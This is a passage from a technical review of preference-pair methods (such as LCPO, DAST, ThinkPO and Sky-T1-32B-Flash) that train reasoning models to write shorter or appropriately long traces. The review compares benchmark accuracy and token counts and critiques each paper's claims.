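| AMC 2023 | 88.0 → 86.9 | 6,966 → 3,108 | 70.6 → 70.5 | 10,162 → 4,026 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8 → 56.1 | 8,789 → 4,222 | 44.7 → 44.8 | 11,715 → 4,921 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.5 → 48.8 | 13,411 → 6,892 | 29.2 → 29.6 | 16,355 → 8,810 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.5 → 36.9 | 14,622 → 8,187 | 22.7 → 22.2 | 15,985 → 7,194 |

Training on only about 400 pairs cut length by 44% to 65% on every benchmark, and most changes in accuracy were small. The 0.8-point drop on MATH-500 amounts to four questions.

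The 2.7-point drop on AIME 2024 is the most worrying result. Hong and colleagues ran each of the competition's 30 questions 16 times, and the 7B model went from 247 correct attempts out of 480 to 234. Random variation between attempts could produce a drop of that size, since the standard error of the difference is up to 3.2 points. However, the 7B model lost accuracy on all four competition sets (AMC, OlympiadBench and both years of AIME), as one would expect if the method slightly reduced accuracy on harder problems. The 1.5B model does not show this pattern.

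The training data contained only mathematics, but traces also became shorter in other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's traces became 53% shorter and its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 52.5%, a gain of seven questions out of 198. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, its output shrank by a third and accuracy rose by half a point, whereas Pan and colleagues saw a collapse with plain DPO. The one clear loss outside mathematics was on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.2%. Because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, that drop is harder to attribute to chance than the larger one on AIME.

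Similar pairs have worked in speech. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, trained a spoken-dialogue model to reason in text before it replies aloud. They then trained it further with length-normalised DPO and an NLL term, on pairs that favoured correct answers and shorter reasoning. This cut the delay before the reply by about 70% without reducing accuracy. Some of those pairs reward correctness as well as brevity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

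### Easy questions compared with the rest

Hong and colleagues also trained the 7B model on all their questions, unfiltered by difficulty. This shortened its MATH-500 traces by 30%, compared with 52% when it trained on only the easy questions and 42% on only the medium ones. On GSM8K, the unfiltered run was slightly less accurate than the easy one (92.3% against 93.0%) and used more tokens (1,180 against 796). On MATH-500, it answered two more questions correctly than the easy run.

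The unfiltered result doesn't fit the paper's explanation that longer chosen traces lead to longer outputs. Its chosen traces were shorter than the medium group's (3,270 tokens against 3,637), yet output length fell less. The 3,270 figure is also puzzling, because averaging the easy, medium and difficult groups in their reported proportions gives about 2,600. A model may learn brevity less consistently from a mix of several kinds of pairs, but the experiment doesn't test this.

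The comparison also can't show whether the easy group did best because its questions were easy or because both traces in each pair were correct, since the medium group used correct-incorrect pairs. A fairer comparison would use correct-correct pairs from medium questions, which can be built whenever at least two of a question's 16 traces are correct.

### Preferring the shorter trace without an answer key

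Su and colleagues dropped the correctness requirement and always preferred the shorter of two sampled traces. Generating two samples per question takes far less compute than generating ten or sixteen. They trained two 1.5B models this way with SimPO on GSM8K and MATH, and average length fell by roughly 30% to 60%. Accuracy fluctuated during training, but they considered it acceptable and saw no significant decline.

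The rule works even though it sometimes favours a wrong answer over a right one, partly because many of its pairs contain two right answers. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview solved 5,354 of the 7,500 MATH training questions in all ten attempts, so at least about 70% of its pairs should be of this kind. The share can be much lower, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which solved only 28% of the GSM8K questions in every attempt.

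When only one of the two traces is correct, it is usually the shorter one. In the eight-trace example, the shorter trace is correct in 10 of the 16 pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect trace. Four of the six exceptions involve the 500-token wrong trace, which is shorter than all four correct ones. Across both models and both datasets, the shortest of ten traces was correct for more than 60% of questions. Length is therefore a rough substitute for the answer key on these datasets, but it would be a poor one on questions where the model tends to give short wrong answers.

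Most of the reduction in tokens came from incorrect traces, which were much longer to begin with. On MATH, DeepScaleR's incorrect traces averaged 6,106 tokens and its correct ones 2,460, so the same percentage cut removes about two and a half times as many tokens from an incorrect trace. On GSM8K, incorrect traces also shrank by a larger percentage. Correct traces became only 10% to 25% shorter, which better indicates how much overthinking the training removed.

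Su and colleagues' results for MATH are hard to reconcile. They report similar percentage reductions in length for correct and incorrect traces. If both shrank by at most about 25%, the overall average could have fallen by 30% or more only if the model also gave fewer wrong answers.

Incorrect traces don't always get shorter, even when the training data favours short traces. Pan and colleagues report the average length of correct MATH-500 answers and of all answers. The average length of wrong answers can be calculated from these figures, and for the 7B model it was about 16,000 tokens both before and after training on the Kimi recipe. The model's average over all answers therefore fell by only 12%, although its correct answers became 25% shorter.

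Shorter wrong answers save money, but they aren't necessarily an improvement, because the model could have solved some of those problems with more reasoning.

### The risk on hard questions

Training on pairs of correct traces rewards brevity without showing the model when brevity is appropriate. Such pairs can only come from questions that the model solved at least twice, so the hardest questions never appear in the data. The pairs don't teach the model to keep going when it hasn't yet found the answer, and it may apply the preference for short traces to problems that need long ones.

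Results on AIME 2024 suggest that this happens. The model that Chen and colleagues trained on traces with one check used 46% fewer tokens there, about the same reduction as on MATH-500, but its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. They describe performance as maintained, which is fair because the difference is one question out of 30. Still, some of the tokens it saved were probably needed.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of each response the model had written by the end of its first correct solution, counting responses without one as zero. Dividing the average by accuracy gives a rough estimate for correct responses alone. By this estimate, the original model reached its first correct solution about 56% of the way through on MATH-500 and about 82% on AIME 2024. Removing everything after that solution would therefore have shortened correct responses by nearly half on MATH-500 but only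 about a fifth on AIME. The rest of the 46% reduction on AIME must have come from reasoning before the first correct solution, or from responses that never reached one. Either could include searching that a hard problem requires.

Kimi k1.5 shows a larger gap, though Moonshot used reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs to shorten its reasoning. The full model scored 96.2% on MATH-500 and 77.5% on AIME 2024, while the short version scored 94.6% and 60.8%. Testing mostly on manageable problems can therefore hide a serious loss on harder ones.

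One reply is that the data adjusts to difficulty automatically. Pan and colleagues found that the shortest correct trace gets longer as questions get harder, so picking it sets a longer target for hard questions. Part of this may be an artefact of sampling. An easy question might have 16 correct traces and a hard one only two, and the shortest of 16 will usually be further below the average length than the shorter of two. The longer target also affects only questions in the training set.

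Hong and colleagues chose the more direct response, which is to restrict the data to easy questions. This keeps training from rewarding short traces on problems where the model often fails. A similar idea appears in reinforcement learning. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a 35B model whose training includes a length term that encourages concise reasoning only once the model has largely mastered a question, leaving it free to explore difficult ones. Its outputs became shorter, while its rewards during training stayed close to those of a run without the length term.

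LCPO's results support this reply on accuracy but not on length. The rationale for training only on easy questions suggests that the model would keep its original length on hard ones, but training shortened its traces at every level of difficulty. The 7B model's traces became 49% shorter on AIME 2024, nearly the same as the 53% on GSM8K, and within MATH-500 they more than halved at every level. The model still writes far more on hard problems than on easy ones. Length now rises steadily with difficulty, whereas before training the model wrote more on the easiest level than on the next two.

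*Shorter but not Worse* (2025) provides further evidence that brevity spreads from easy questions to hard ones. Reinforcement learning pipelines often discard easy problems, so the model learns mainly from problems that need long reasoning. Keeping moderately easy problems and giving them extra weight produced a model that solved harder problems without writing longer solutions, even though training had no explicit length penalty. Training on easy questions can therefore shorten reasoning on hard ones without obvious harm, but a trainer who wants to keep long reasoning on hard questions would need data that rewards it there.

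## Pairs that prefer the longer of two incorrect traces

Preferring the longer of two incorrect traces is one way to reward long reasoning on hard questions. The rationale is that a short wrong trace suggests the model stopped too soon, when more reasoning might have helped it find its mistake or try another method.

Both traces are incorrect, so the model can't learn from the pair what a right answer looks like, only how a longer attempt differs from a shorter one. Whether that helps depends on why the model failed. More reasoning could fix a trace that skipped a check, but it won't help if the model doesn't know the theorem the problem requires.

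### How DAST scores traces

The main experiment with these pairs is DAST (Difficulty-Adaptive Slow Thinking), which Shen and colleagues used to train the 7B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. DAST's scores depend on the token length budget, which is the target length for each question.

The first step is to sample 20 traces per question, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and compute the pass rate p. The budget is then

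$$L_{\text{budget}} = p \cdot \bar{L}_{\text{correct}} + (1-p) \cdot L_{\max},$$

where L̄_correct is the average length of the correct traces and L_max is the cap. If the model always solves the question, the budget is the average length of its correct traces. If it never does, the budget is the full 4,096 tokens. Harder questions therefore get more room.

The second step scores each trace. For a trace of L tokens, let λ be its relative distance from the budget, λ = (L − L_budget)/L_budget. The reward is

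$$R = \begin{cases} \max(0.5 - 0.5\lambda,\; 0.1) & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ \min(0.9\lambda - 0.1,\; -0.1) & \text{if it is incorrect.} \end{cases}$$

A correct trace that exactly meets the budget scores 0.5. A shorter one scores more, up to nearly 1, and a longer one scores less, down to a minimum of 0.1, reached at 1.8 times the budget. An incorrect trace scores close to −1 if it is very short. Its score rises with length to −0.1 at the budget and stays there for longer traces, so every correct trace scores higher than every incorrect one.

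In the eight-trace example, half the traces are correct and those average 1,350 tokens, so the budget is 0.5 × 1,350 + 0.5 × 4,096 = 2,723 tokens. The rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Length in tokens | λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | −0.78 | 0.89 |
| Correct | 900 | −0.67 | 0.83 |
| Correct | 1,400 | −0.49 | 0.74 |
| Correct | 2,500 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| Incorrect | 500 | −0.82 | −0.83 |
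| Incorrect | 1,200 | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| Incorrect | 3,000 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Incorrect (cut off) | 4,096 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The third step picks the correct-correct pair and the incorrect-incorrect pair with the largest reward gaps. Among the correct traces, it picks the 600-token trace over the 2,500-token trace, a gap of 0.35. Among the incorrect traces, it rejects the 500-token trace, but the chosen trace could be either the 3,000-token or the 4,096-token one. Both exceed the budget and score −0.10, so the gap is 0.73 either way. A trace that gave a wrong answer and a trace that gave none therefore earn the same reward, and Shen and colleagues give no rule for breaking such ties.

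When the model never solves a question, the budget equals the cap, so only a trace that hits the cap can earn the full −0.10. The formula therefore always scores unfinished text above a finished attempt, rather than tying them, on the questions where these pairs matter most.

The budget also depends on the token cap used in sampling, which has nothing to do with the question. With the same correct traces and pass rate, a cap of 8,192 tokens would have raised the budget from 2,723 to 4,771.

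The fourth step discards the pairs with the smallest gaps. Without this step, the reduction in length almost disappeared, which Shen and colleagues attribute to incorrect-incorrect pairs in which both traces are long and hard to tell apart. With a suitable threshold, the 32B model's answers to the 100 tuning questions became 47% shorter.

The scoring rule easily produces such pairs on questions the model usually solves. Suppose 18 of 20 traces are correct and average 1,000 tokens. The budget is then about 1,310 tokens, so two wrong traces of 1,500 and 3,000 tokens both score −0.10, leaving no gap between their scores. This is probably one reason so few incorrect-incorrect pairs remain in the final data.

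### Results and the effect of each pair type

Shen and colleagues trained both models with SimPO for one pass over the pairs. On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, as well as on the two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose or stayed the same:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MATH-500 | 93.2 → 93.6 | 4,039 → 3,309 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 60.0 → 70.0 | 10,603 → 10,804 |
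| 7B | GPQA | 48.0 → 51.5 | 8,021 → 7,684 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 94.4 → 95.8 | 3,782 → 2,044 |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3 → 76.7 | 10,955 → 7,023 |
| 32B | GPQA | 65.2 → 65.2 | 6,410 → 5,535 |

The abstract's claim that DAST cuts tokens by over 30% on average is true of the 32B model, but the 7B model saves only about 7% on average across the three benchmarks. The accuracy figures come from a single run in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The 7B model's ten-point gain on AIME amounts to only three questions.

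The 32B results are the best evidence for DAST. When Shen and colleagues trained this model only to prefer the shortest correct trace to the longest, its accuracy on AIME fell from 73.3% to 36.7%, with an average of 2,580 tokens. DAST avoided that drop, and it shortened traces by 58.5% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and by 40.8% on the hardest, as a method that adapts to difficulty should.

Shen and colleagues trained the 7B model on each kind of pair alone to separate their effects. The last column below is not in the paper, but it follows from the accuracy and the other two lengths.

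| Pairs used in training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens, all answers | Tokens, correct answers | Tokens, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.2% | 4,039 | 3,507 | About 11,300 |
| Both kinds | 93.6% | 3,309 | 2,709 | About 12,100 |
| Correct-correct only | 90.0% | 1,625 | 1,300 | About 4,600 |
| Incorrect-incorrect only | 94.6% | 4,759 | 3,997 | About 18,100 |

Incorrect-incorrect pairs made up only 8.7% of the 7B model's data, or about 900 pairs (12.3% for the 32B model). Yet adding them to the correct-correct pairs reversed about 70% of the shortening and recovered 18 correct answers out of 500.

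The SimPO parameter β may explain this large effect. Shen and colleagues set it to 200, at least 80 times the values that worked well in SimPO's original chat experiments. When β is very large, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by more than a tiny margin hardly affects training, while a wrongly ranked pair has nearly its full effect. The number of pairs of each kind may therefore not reflect how much they influence training.

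Training on incorrect-incorrect pairs alone gave the highest accuracy in the table, answering seven more questions correctly than the original model. About 70% of the additional tokens went into correct answers. A few of those answers were newly correct and probably long, but the average correct answer grew by 14%, so the model also seems to have overthought more on questions it could already solve. Wrong answers grew by about 60% to an average of 18,100 tokens, so some probably reached the 32,768-token limit, perhaps because training used unfinished traces as preferred responses.

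### Reruns by other researchers

Two other groups tested DAST and found less benefit. Hong and colleagues evaluated the released 7B model alongside their own at a temperature of 0.6, with 16 runs per question on the two smallest competition sets. They also report results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and WinoGrande, which tests common sense with fill-in-the-blank questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original → DAST (%) | Tokens, original → DAST | Change in length |
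|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8 → 91.2 | 1,677 → 1,092 | −35% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 → 91.2 | 4,223 → 3,563 | −16% |
| Minerva-Math | 36.8 → 36.0 | 5,926 → 8,119 | +37% |
| AMC 2023 | 88.0 → 87.7 | 6,966 → 6,422 | −8% |
| OlympiadBench | 56.8 → 55.3 | 8,789 → 10,339 | +18% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.5 → 50.8 | 13,411 → 15,430 | +15% |
| MMLU | 65.3 → 65.6 | 1,858 → 2,468 | +33% |
| GPQA | 49.0 → 48.0 | 9,237 → 10,819 | +17% |
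| WinoGrande | 61.2 → 59.4 | 1,042 → 1,630 | +56% |

The saving on MATH-500 is close to the 18% that Shen and colleagues reported. (Hong and colleagues list an average change of +11.38% for the six mathematics benchmarks, but that is the sum of the six percentages. The mean is about +1.9%.)

In mathematics, the changes in length partly fit DAST's aim. Traces became much shorter on grade-school problems and longer on two of the three competition sets with the longest traces. But accuracy fell slightly on all six mathematics benchmarks, so the extra tokens on hard problems did not visibly help. The ten-point improvement on AIME also disappeared with 16 attempts per question.

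Outside mathematics, DAST failed to adapt trace length to difficulty. The original model wrote short traces on MMLU and WinoGrande, which suggests that these questions were easy for it, yet DAST made those traces a third to a half longer. On WinoGrande, accuracy also fell by almost two points. Training on difficult mathematics seems to have taught the model to keep reasoning even on questions that didn't need it.

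Pan and colleagues retrained DAST from the paper's description and averaged results over 16 runs per test. Their 7B model's correct answers on MATH-500 became 12% shorter, compared with 23% in the original paper. On the three competitions and on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, correct answers were 4% to 15% shorter. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points on the four mathematics benchmarks and rose by 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

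Their figures also imply that wrong MATH-500 answers shrank from about 15,700 tokens to about 10,300. Those answers should have become longer if the incorrect-incorrect pairs had taught the model to keep going when it was failing. However, the retrained model may differ from the original in its sampling settings. Pan and colleagues capped their own traces at 8,192 tokens, and if they used the same traces for DAST, the budgets were larger too.

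At 1.5B parameters, the retrained model's correct answers became 21% to 33% shorter on the three competitions and LiveCodeBench. Accuracy held steady or improved slightly on three of the four benchmarks, but on AIME 2024, where DAST should have done the most to protect long reasoning, it fell from 31.0% to 26.7%, or 21 fewer correct attempts out of 480. The loss function may explain some of the shortfall in these reruns, since Pan and colleagues got better results from the same pairs with a different one.

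Neither group tested the 32B model, which had the strongest original results. Hong and colleagues note that the official repository contains only the 7B version, so checking the 32B results would require retraining that model.

### Did the short wrong traces stop too soon?

If a model fails because it stops too soon, a similar model that solves the same question should write more. Su and colleagues report average lengths that allow this comparison for two 1.5B models on MATH, with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. On questions that DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview failed in all ten attempts but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved at least once, the two models wrote nearly the same amount, averaging 5,240 and 5,412 tokens respectively. On questions that only DeepScaleR ever solved, the DeepSeek model wrote more than DeepScaleR did (7,387 tokens against 6,646).

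Results on GSM8K give the rationale some support. On the questions that only DeepScaleR ever solved, the DeepSeek model averaged about 1,000 tokens and DeepScaleR about 3,100. Longer reasoning might have helped the DeepSeek model, but it writes less on GSM8K in general, so the difference doesn't show that brevity caused its failures.

Another test is to train the model to prefer the shorter of two incorrect traces, as Hong and colleagues did with their group of difficult questions. If short wrong traces reflect a harmful habit of giving up, rewarding them should make the model worse. But the model got only one fewer question right on MATH-500, and on GSM8K its accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.5% while its responses became 19% shorter.

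Hong and colleagues conclude that their loss captures the length preference and works despite wrong answers in the training data. The run is weaker evidence against DAST's rationale, because they evaluated this version only on two benchmarks that the model mostly solves, where becoming less persistent would do little damage. The chosen traces were also, on average, longer than the training context, so many comparisons must have involved unfinished text on both sides.

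Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the other form of underthinking, in which a model abandons a promising line of reasoning, in *SteadyThought*. They trained four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to stay with a line that leads to the right answer. Average length fell by 19% to 35%, and average accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 points. Because reducing this kind of underthinking made traces shorter, preferring the longer of two wrong traces could well encourage it. A longer wrong trace might also just be a longer defense of the model's first answer, so it doesn't necessarily show less premature confidence.

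### Useful persistence or an offset to shortening

DAST's ablation has a simpler explanation than persistence. Correct-correct pairs push the model towards short traces, incorrect-incorrect pairs push it towards long ones, and training on both leaves trace length somewhere in between. On this account, fewer correct-correct pairs or less training might have worked just as well. Testing this would mean using correct-correct pairs alone to shorten a model's traces to about 3,300 tokens, then comparing its accuracy with DAST's 93.6%, but Shen and colleagues don't report such a run.

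The LCPO model of Hong and colleagues offers a partial substitute, because they trained it only on correct-correct pairs from easy questions. In their evaluation, it was more accurate than DAST on four of the six mathematics benchmarks and used fewer tokens on all six. DAST was ahead by 0.8 points on AMC 2023 and by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 (ten correct attempts out of 480), but it used more than twice as many tokens on both. If DAST taught useful persistence, the benefit was small. The two methods also differ in their loss functions and amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

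The pairs may have done more than offset shortening. The model trained only on incorrect-incorrect pairs had no shortening to offset, but it still answered seven more questions correctly on MATH-500. However, that gain comes from one run, and Shen and colleagues didn't report this model's score on a harder benchmark, where persistence should matter more.

The other result is the 32B model's performance on AIME, where DAST used 36% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the shortest correct traces, which shortens a model's outputs more gently than preference pairs do, gave 66.7% accuracy with 8,204 tokens. DAST reached 76.7% with 7,023. The difference of three questions is too small to be conclusive, but DAST's outputs were both shorter and more accurate here, so milder shortening can't fully explain its result.

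Even if longer reasoning helps on some failed questions, the trainer has to know where to stop. DAST's budget limits the reward for wrong traces, but when a question has no correct samples, that limit is just the sampling cap, which doesn't show how much reasoning the question needs or whether any amount would be enough.

### Preferring long traces on every question

A broader approach is to prefer long traces whether or not the model tends to fail. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (ThinkPO; Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used long traces from DeepSeek-R1 as the chosen responses and short solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the rejected ones, then trained several models with DPO. The two answers matched in 8,080 of the roughly 10,000 pairs and differed in the other 2,000. An earlier filter had already removed wrong mathematical solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 set. ThinkPO therefore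 mostly prefers the longer of two correct traces, the reverse of the usual pair. Neither trace comes from the model being trained.

The paper reports an 8.6% gain in accuracy for a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had already undergone ordinary fine-tuning on the long traces. That figure is the average of the relative changes on five benchmarks. More than three quarters of it comes from AIME, where an increase from six correct answers to eight counts as a 33.5% gain. The model's average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.4%, while its average response grew from 9,117 tokens to 11,040.

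The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B bear more directly on DAST, since it is the same model:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, before → after ThinkPO (%) | Tokens, before → after ThinkPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.2 → 87.6 | 619 → 668 |
| MATH-500 | 87.4 → 91.2 | 2,577 → 3,021 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 → 58.6 | 7,196 → 7,383 |
| GPQA | 47.0 → 49.5 | 4,895 → 5,604 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 → 43.3 | 11,419 → 12,875 |

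The apparently large gain on MATH-500 starts from an unusually low baseline. Shen et al., Hong et al. and Pan et al. each measured between 92% and 94% for the untrained model, so 91.2% is below their starting scores. A difference in the test set-up, such as a tighter output limit, may explain both the low baseline and part of the gain. On AIME, where long reasoning should help most, the model got four fewer questions right. Yang et al. point out that a few questions can change the score a lot on such a small test, but the same caveat applies to their AIME gains with other models.

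They also tested whether a larger difference in length makes a pair more useful. They trained three versions of Bespoke-Stratos-7B, another model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces, each on a set of 1,000 pairs. The average length differences in the three sets were 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens. The version trained on the smallest difference did best overall, mostly because of AIME, where the three versions answered eight, four and five questions correctly. On the other benchmarks, their scores were within about three points of one another.

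If length itself produced the benefit, the largest length differences should have helped most. The model may instead have learned habits that take more tokens, such as checking a step or reconsidering an assumption. Yang and colleagues suggest that traces closer in length are more alike, which makes the comparison easier to learn from. The three sets may also differ in difficulty, because harder questions tend to produce longer DeepSeek-R1 traces.

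*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) recommends nearly the opposite for small models that learn from a larger model's traces. It reports that DPO tends to cause "formalistic long-time thinking", which seems to mean long reasoning with little substance. Its recipe uses the shortest correct traces as the chosen responses for DPO. It uses the longest correct traces for ordinary fine-tuning, where trace length made no such difference in preliminary experiments.

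### Counting blocks as well as tokens

*Think in Blocks* (Zhu, Chen and Mao, 2025) builds on DAST by making the amount of reasoning explicit. Its model, based on Qwen3-8B, first outputs the number of reasoning blocks it will generate, which can be zero, and then generates them. Training consists of fine-tuning to teach the format, then DPO on about 4,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning.

The pairs use DAST's reward function with an added condition. The chosen trace must score higher by more than a set threshold, and it can't have more blocks than the rejected one. This excludes many pairs that DAST would accept. Suppose the 3,000-token wrong trace in the eight-trace example had five blocks and the 500-token one had two. DAST would prefer the longer trace, but Zhu and colleagues would drop the pair. A longer wrong trace can be chosen only if it has the same number of blocks or fewer, so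 the pairs can reward fuller reasoning but not additional stages of it.

Their budget formula also differs from DAST's, probably because of a misprint. The formula omits the factor (1 − p) in front of the cap and averages the length of all traces instead of only the correct ones. For the eight-trace example, it gives 4,983 tokens, which is more than the cap. Under this formula, the budget would rise with the pass rate, so easy questions would get larger budgets than hard ones with equally long traces. No wrong trace could exceed the budget, and the reward for wrong traces would increase with length up to the cap.

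On 1,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, the original model scored 85.5%. Accuracy fell to 61.6% after fine-tuning, rose to 81.8% after DPO and reached 85.3% after reinforcement learning. DPO raised accuracy on the hardest questions from 44.6% to 72.5% and lengthened correct answers from 5,507 tokens to 6,077. The final model's correct answers were 25% shorter than the original's.

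That recovery is weak evidence about incorrect-incorrect pairs. Nearly all of the improvement could come from a drop in what Zhu and colleagues call bad cases, apparently responses that broke down or ran on without finishing. Their share fell from 27.8% to 5.1% during DPO. The selection rule also allows pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace, and the paper has no run that separates the two kinds of pair.

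Zhu and colleagues directly tested whether more reasoning helps by forcing the final model to use at least seven blocks on every question, which made its correct answers 32% longer. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 74.9% to 77.0%, so a little more reasoning may have helped there. Accuracy on the easiest questions fell from 92.0% to 74.2%, partly because the model sometimes found the right answer early and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

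## Pairs that set a correct trace against an incorrect one

A correct-incorrect pair shows the model a right answer, which a pair of wrong traces does not. The two traces usually differ in length, so the model also learns a preference about length.

In the eight-trace example, the correct traces have 600, 900, 1,400 and 2,500 tokens, and the incorrect ones have 500, 1,200, 3,000 and 4,096. If a trainer prefers the 600-token trace to the 4,096-token one, the model can satisfy the pair by reasoning better or just by writing less. Preferring the 2,500-token trace to the 500-token one penalises a hasty answer, but the model can satisfy that pair just by writing more. With both pairs in the data, the model can't satisfy both through a general preference for short or long traces.

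Pairing correct and incorrect traces at random would still favour brevity, because incorrect traces are usually longer. Traces cut off at the length limit explain only part of this difference. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that incorrect responses tend to be longer in nearly all the models it covers, even well below the limit.

A shorter trace can still contain more overthinking. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that successful traces can contain more overthinking than failed traces for the same question. This makes sense because a trace that never finds the answer can't keep reasoning after it. Preferring correct traces could therefore also reinforce redundant checks after the answer. Most designs limit this risk by choosing the shortest correct trace.

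### Rejecting the longest and the shortest wrong trace

*Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined both directions. The researchers, who are not the team behind ThinkPO, started from a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that they had already fine-tuned on short correct traces. They sampled eight responses to each of 4,500 MATH problems and the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023.

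The chosen response is always the shortest correct one, and the main pair rejects the longest incorrect one. A second pair, meant to keep the model from underthinking, rejects the shortest incorrect response, but only if it is shorter than the chosen one. In the example, the 600-token trace is chosen over the 4,096-token trace in the main pair and over the 500-token trace in the second. Without the 500-token trace, the shortest incorrect trace would have 1,200 tokens, so there would be no second pair.

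Yang and colleagues compared DPO on these pairs with further fine-tuning on only the shortest correct responses. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 95.8%, 412 tokens | 91.5%, 1,883 tokens | 43.3%, 7,260 tokens |
| Fine-tuned on shortest correct | 95.5%, 366 tokens | 90.8%, 1,701 tokens | 44.0%, 6,612 tokens |
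| DPO on the pairs | 95.8%, 385 tokens | 91.6%, 1,732 tokens | 46.0%, 6,427 tokens |

The paper concludes that DPO improved both efficiency and effectiveness, but the evidence for efficiency is stronger. Traces became 7% to 11% shorter without a loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose by only four correct attempts out of 150 on AIME and by less than one question per run on MATH-500.

The reduction in length is small compared with the 44% to 65% that Hong and colleagues got from correct-correct pairs, probably because this model already wrote fairly short traces. DPO also shortened traces most on AIME, the hardest benchmark, whereas fine-tuning shortened them most on GSM8K. This may be because a correct-incorrect pair needs at least one wrong response, so these pairs come from questions that are harder for the model. The paper doesn't test the second kind of pair separately, so it is unclear whether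 those pairs prevented any underthinking.

### Sky-T1-32B-Flash

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, added correct-incorrect pairs to repair damage caused by correct-correct pairs. *Think Less, Achieve More* (Griggs, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Sky-T1-32B-Flash. The team sampled eight responses from the earlier Sky-T1-32B-Preview for each of 12,000 mathematics questions and marked the shortest correct response as preferred over the longest correct one.

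Training on these pairs shortened the model's responses and mostly preserved accuracy on MATH-500 overall, on science questions and on general knowledge. Accuracy fell on AIME 2024, the hardest level of MATH-500, and the medium and hard problems in LiveCodeBench. The team took this as a sign of underthinking and added about 1,000 pairs that reject the shortest incorrect response in favor of the shortest correct response longer than it. The model then matched its predecessor again on the hardest mathematics. Another 500 pairs, made from correct solutions to programming problems, did the same for code.

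The final data contained about 10,000 pairs. The team also cut the chosen mathematics traces down to the first correct solution and one more, and trained with SimPO. NovaSky reports these results:

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.6 → 88.6 | 2,124 → 1,417 | −33% |
| AIME 2024 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 6,881 → 4,365 | −37% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 87.4 → 89.0 | 3,415 → 2,265 | −34% |
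| LiveCodeBench, medium | 56.8 → 56.3 | 8,263 → 4,389 | −47% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 17.9 → 17.9 | 14,564 → 6,199 | −57% |
| MMLU | 82.4 → 81.7 | 1,087 → 799 | −26% |
| GPQA | 56.8 → 56.6 | 3,503 → 2,148 | −39% |

(The model card gives the change on MMLU as −17%, which doesn't match its own token counts.)

This is a good result for a recipe that cost about $275 in computing. The reason the extra pairs helped is less clear. They may have taught the model to avoid hasty answers, or only offset some of the shortening, as DAST's incorrect-incorrect pairs might have done. They made up about a tenth of the data, a similar share to DAST's pairs.

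The rule also tends to produce pairs with similar lengths, because it picks the shortest correct response that qualifies. In the example, the preferred response has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 500. A model can learn little about length from such a pair, so the benefit may have come mostly from contrasting a right answer with a wrong one.

### Why the same pairs did not help DAST

Shen and colleagues tried adding correct-incorrect pairs to DAST and found no benefit. For each question, they took the pair with the largest difference in reward. The 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.6% to 93.2%, a difference of two questions, and its average length barely changed, from 3,309 tokens to 3,296. They left explaining this result to future work.

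Under DAST's reward formula, the largest gap is usually between the shortest correct trace and the shortest incorrect one. In the eight-trace example, that is again 600 over 500, with a gap of 1.72. All three designs include this pair, but they choose differently without the 500-token trace:

| Design | Pair in the example | Pair without the 500-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, main pair | 600 over 4,096 | 600 over 4,096 |
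| Yang and colleagues, second pair | 600 over 500 | None |
| Griggs and colleagues | 600 over 500 | 1,400 over 1,200 |
| Shen and colleagues, added pair | 600 over 500 | 600 over 1,200 |

The null result is therefore mainly about rejecting short wrong traces. It doesn't show whether rejecting long ones would have helped.

DAST's result also doesn't contradict NovaSky's, because the two teams added their pairs to different data. NovaSky's original pairs contained no wrong answers. DAST's original pairs already ranked the 600-token trace above the 2,500-token one, and a longer wrong trace above the 500-token one, so the new pair only recombined two traces that were already in the training set. On this account, incorrect-incorrect pairs and NovaSky's correct-incorrect pairs are partial substitutes. This can't explain the result for every question, since fewer than one in ten of DAST's original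 pairs were incorrect-incorrect. MATH-500 may also have been too easy to show a benefit, given that NovaSky saw its losses on harder problems.

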